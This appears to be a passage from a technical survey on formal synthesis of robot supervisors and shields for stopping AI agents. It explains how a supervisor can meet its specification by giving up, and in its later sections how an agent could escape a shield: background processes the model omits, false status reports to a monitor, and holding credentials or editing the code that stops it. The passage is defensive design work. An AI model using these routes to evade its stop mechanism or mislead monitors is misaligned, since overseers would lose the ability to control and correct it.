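Another approach is to synthesise the whole decision-making program from the specification, leaving no learned policy to correct. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, do this for robot supervisors, which choose the robot's next activity (planning a route, moving, grasping an object or landing) after the previous one returns "completed" or "failure". The specifications use the GR(1) format of assumptions and guarantees.

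Failures make liveness awkward. If an activity can fail every time, no supervisor can promise to reach the goal, so the designer has to say something about retries. Let a mean that the supervisor activates the coffee grinder and d that the grinder reports completion. The obvious assumption is

GF(a → X d),

which is meant to express that repeated attempts eventually succeed. But the implication is true at every step where a is false. If the supervisor writes a log entry after each failure, a is false infinitely often, and the grinder can fail every time without breaking the assumption.

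The natural repair is to add a flag p, for "pending", which becomes true when the supervisor starts the grinder and stays true until the grinder completes. The assumption then becomes GF(p → X d). Log entries no longer satisfy it, because p remains true while the supervisor writes them.

This creates a worse problem, because the supervisor controls p. It can make the assumption false just by giving up after the grinder's first failure, since the flag then stays true forever and completion never comes. The supervisor then meets its specification without reaching its goal, like the robot that parked in the maze.

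Conner and colleagues compare this with a formulation that puts the retries into the supervisor's own goal:

GF(goal ∨ an activity has just failed).

Without a pending flag, this version produced supervisors that could run on the robot software in all six comparisons, under both ways of encoding the activities. No other combination did so within the computing limits. The comparisons covered a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter. With the pending flag and the first formulation, the synthesis tool could report success but return a supervisor that entered a cycle from which it could not reach the goal.

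An auditing program found these cycles before deployment. It explores the finished supervisor and checks for deadlocks, breaches of the reporting rules, and states from which the goal is unreachable. The last check tests AG EF goal on the supervisor that will run. If it fails, the software does not build the controller. In real flights, an audited supervisor guided a quadcopter through its mission and followed the planned branch for handling failures when position tracking dropped out. Conner and colleagues present the flights as qualitative evidence that the parts work together.

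The preferred formula guarantees the goal only if the total number of failures is finite. An activity that keeps failing satisfies the formula forever, even if it succeeds in between and passes the audit. In a specification for overrides, the corresponding formula would count a failed attempt to stop as progress, so an agent that keeps trying and failing to close a database connection would satisfy it. A designer who adopts this formula for a stop order should add a limit on failed attempts, after which a separate process ends the run.

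### The action model and the actuator

A shield's guarantee covers only the game graph, so the graph must contain everything the agent can do. If the agent can start a background process that the graph omits, the shield can bring the modelled agent to S while the process keeps working. The archive program that VIGIL missed shows how easily this happens with tools that run arbitrary code. Anand and colleagues can handle actions that are known to be lost. They leave out an action that is briefly unavailable, and mark one that is permanently lost as unsafe before they adjust the template. But if *yield* is the only way out of P and it no longer works, no template can get the agent out of P.

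The reports the shield receives must also be accurate. The robot supervisor responds correctly to whichever outcome it receives, but it fails if a navigation component reports "landed" in mid-air. An agent that writes its own status messages could mislead a monitor in the same way, so the proposition c should come from the operating system's list of running processes, not from the agent's claim that it has stopped.

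Finally, the mechanism that carries out the shield's decisions and stops the agent must be separate from the agent, just as VIGIL runs outside the agent and treats the agent and its skills as untrusted. If the agent has the password to the account that can end its process, or can edit the program that samples from the adjusted probabilities, removing tool calls from the list of choices achieves nothing. An engineer can check the separation before deployment by giving the modelled agent every permission the real one has, including access to cloud accounts, and testing AG⟨⟨human⟩⟩F c with the agent as the opponent.
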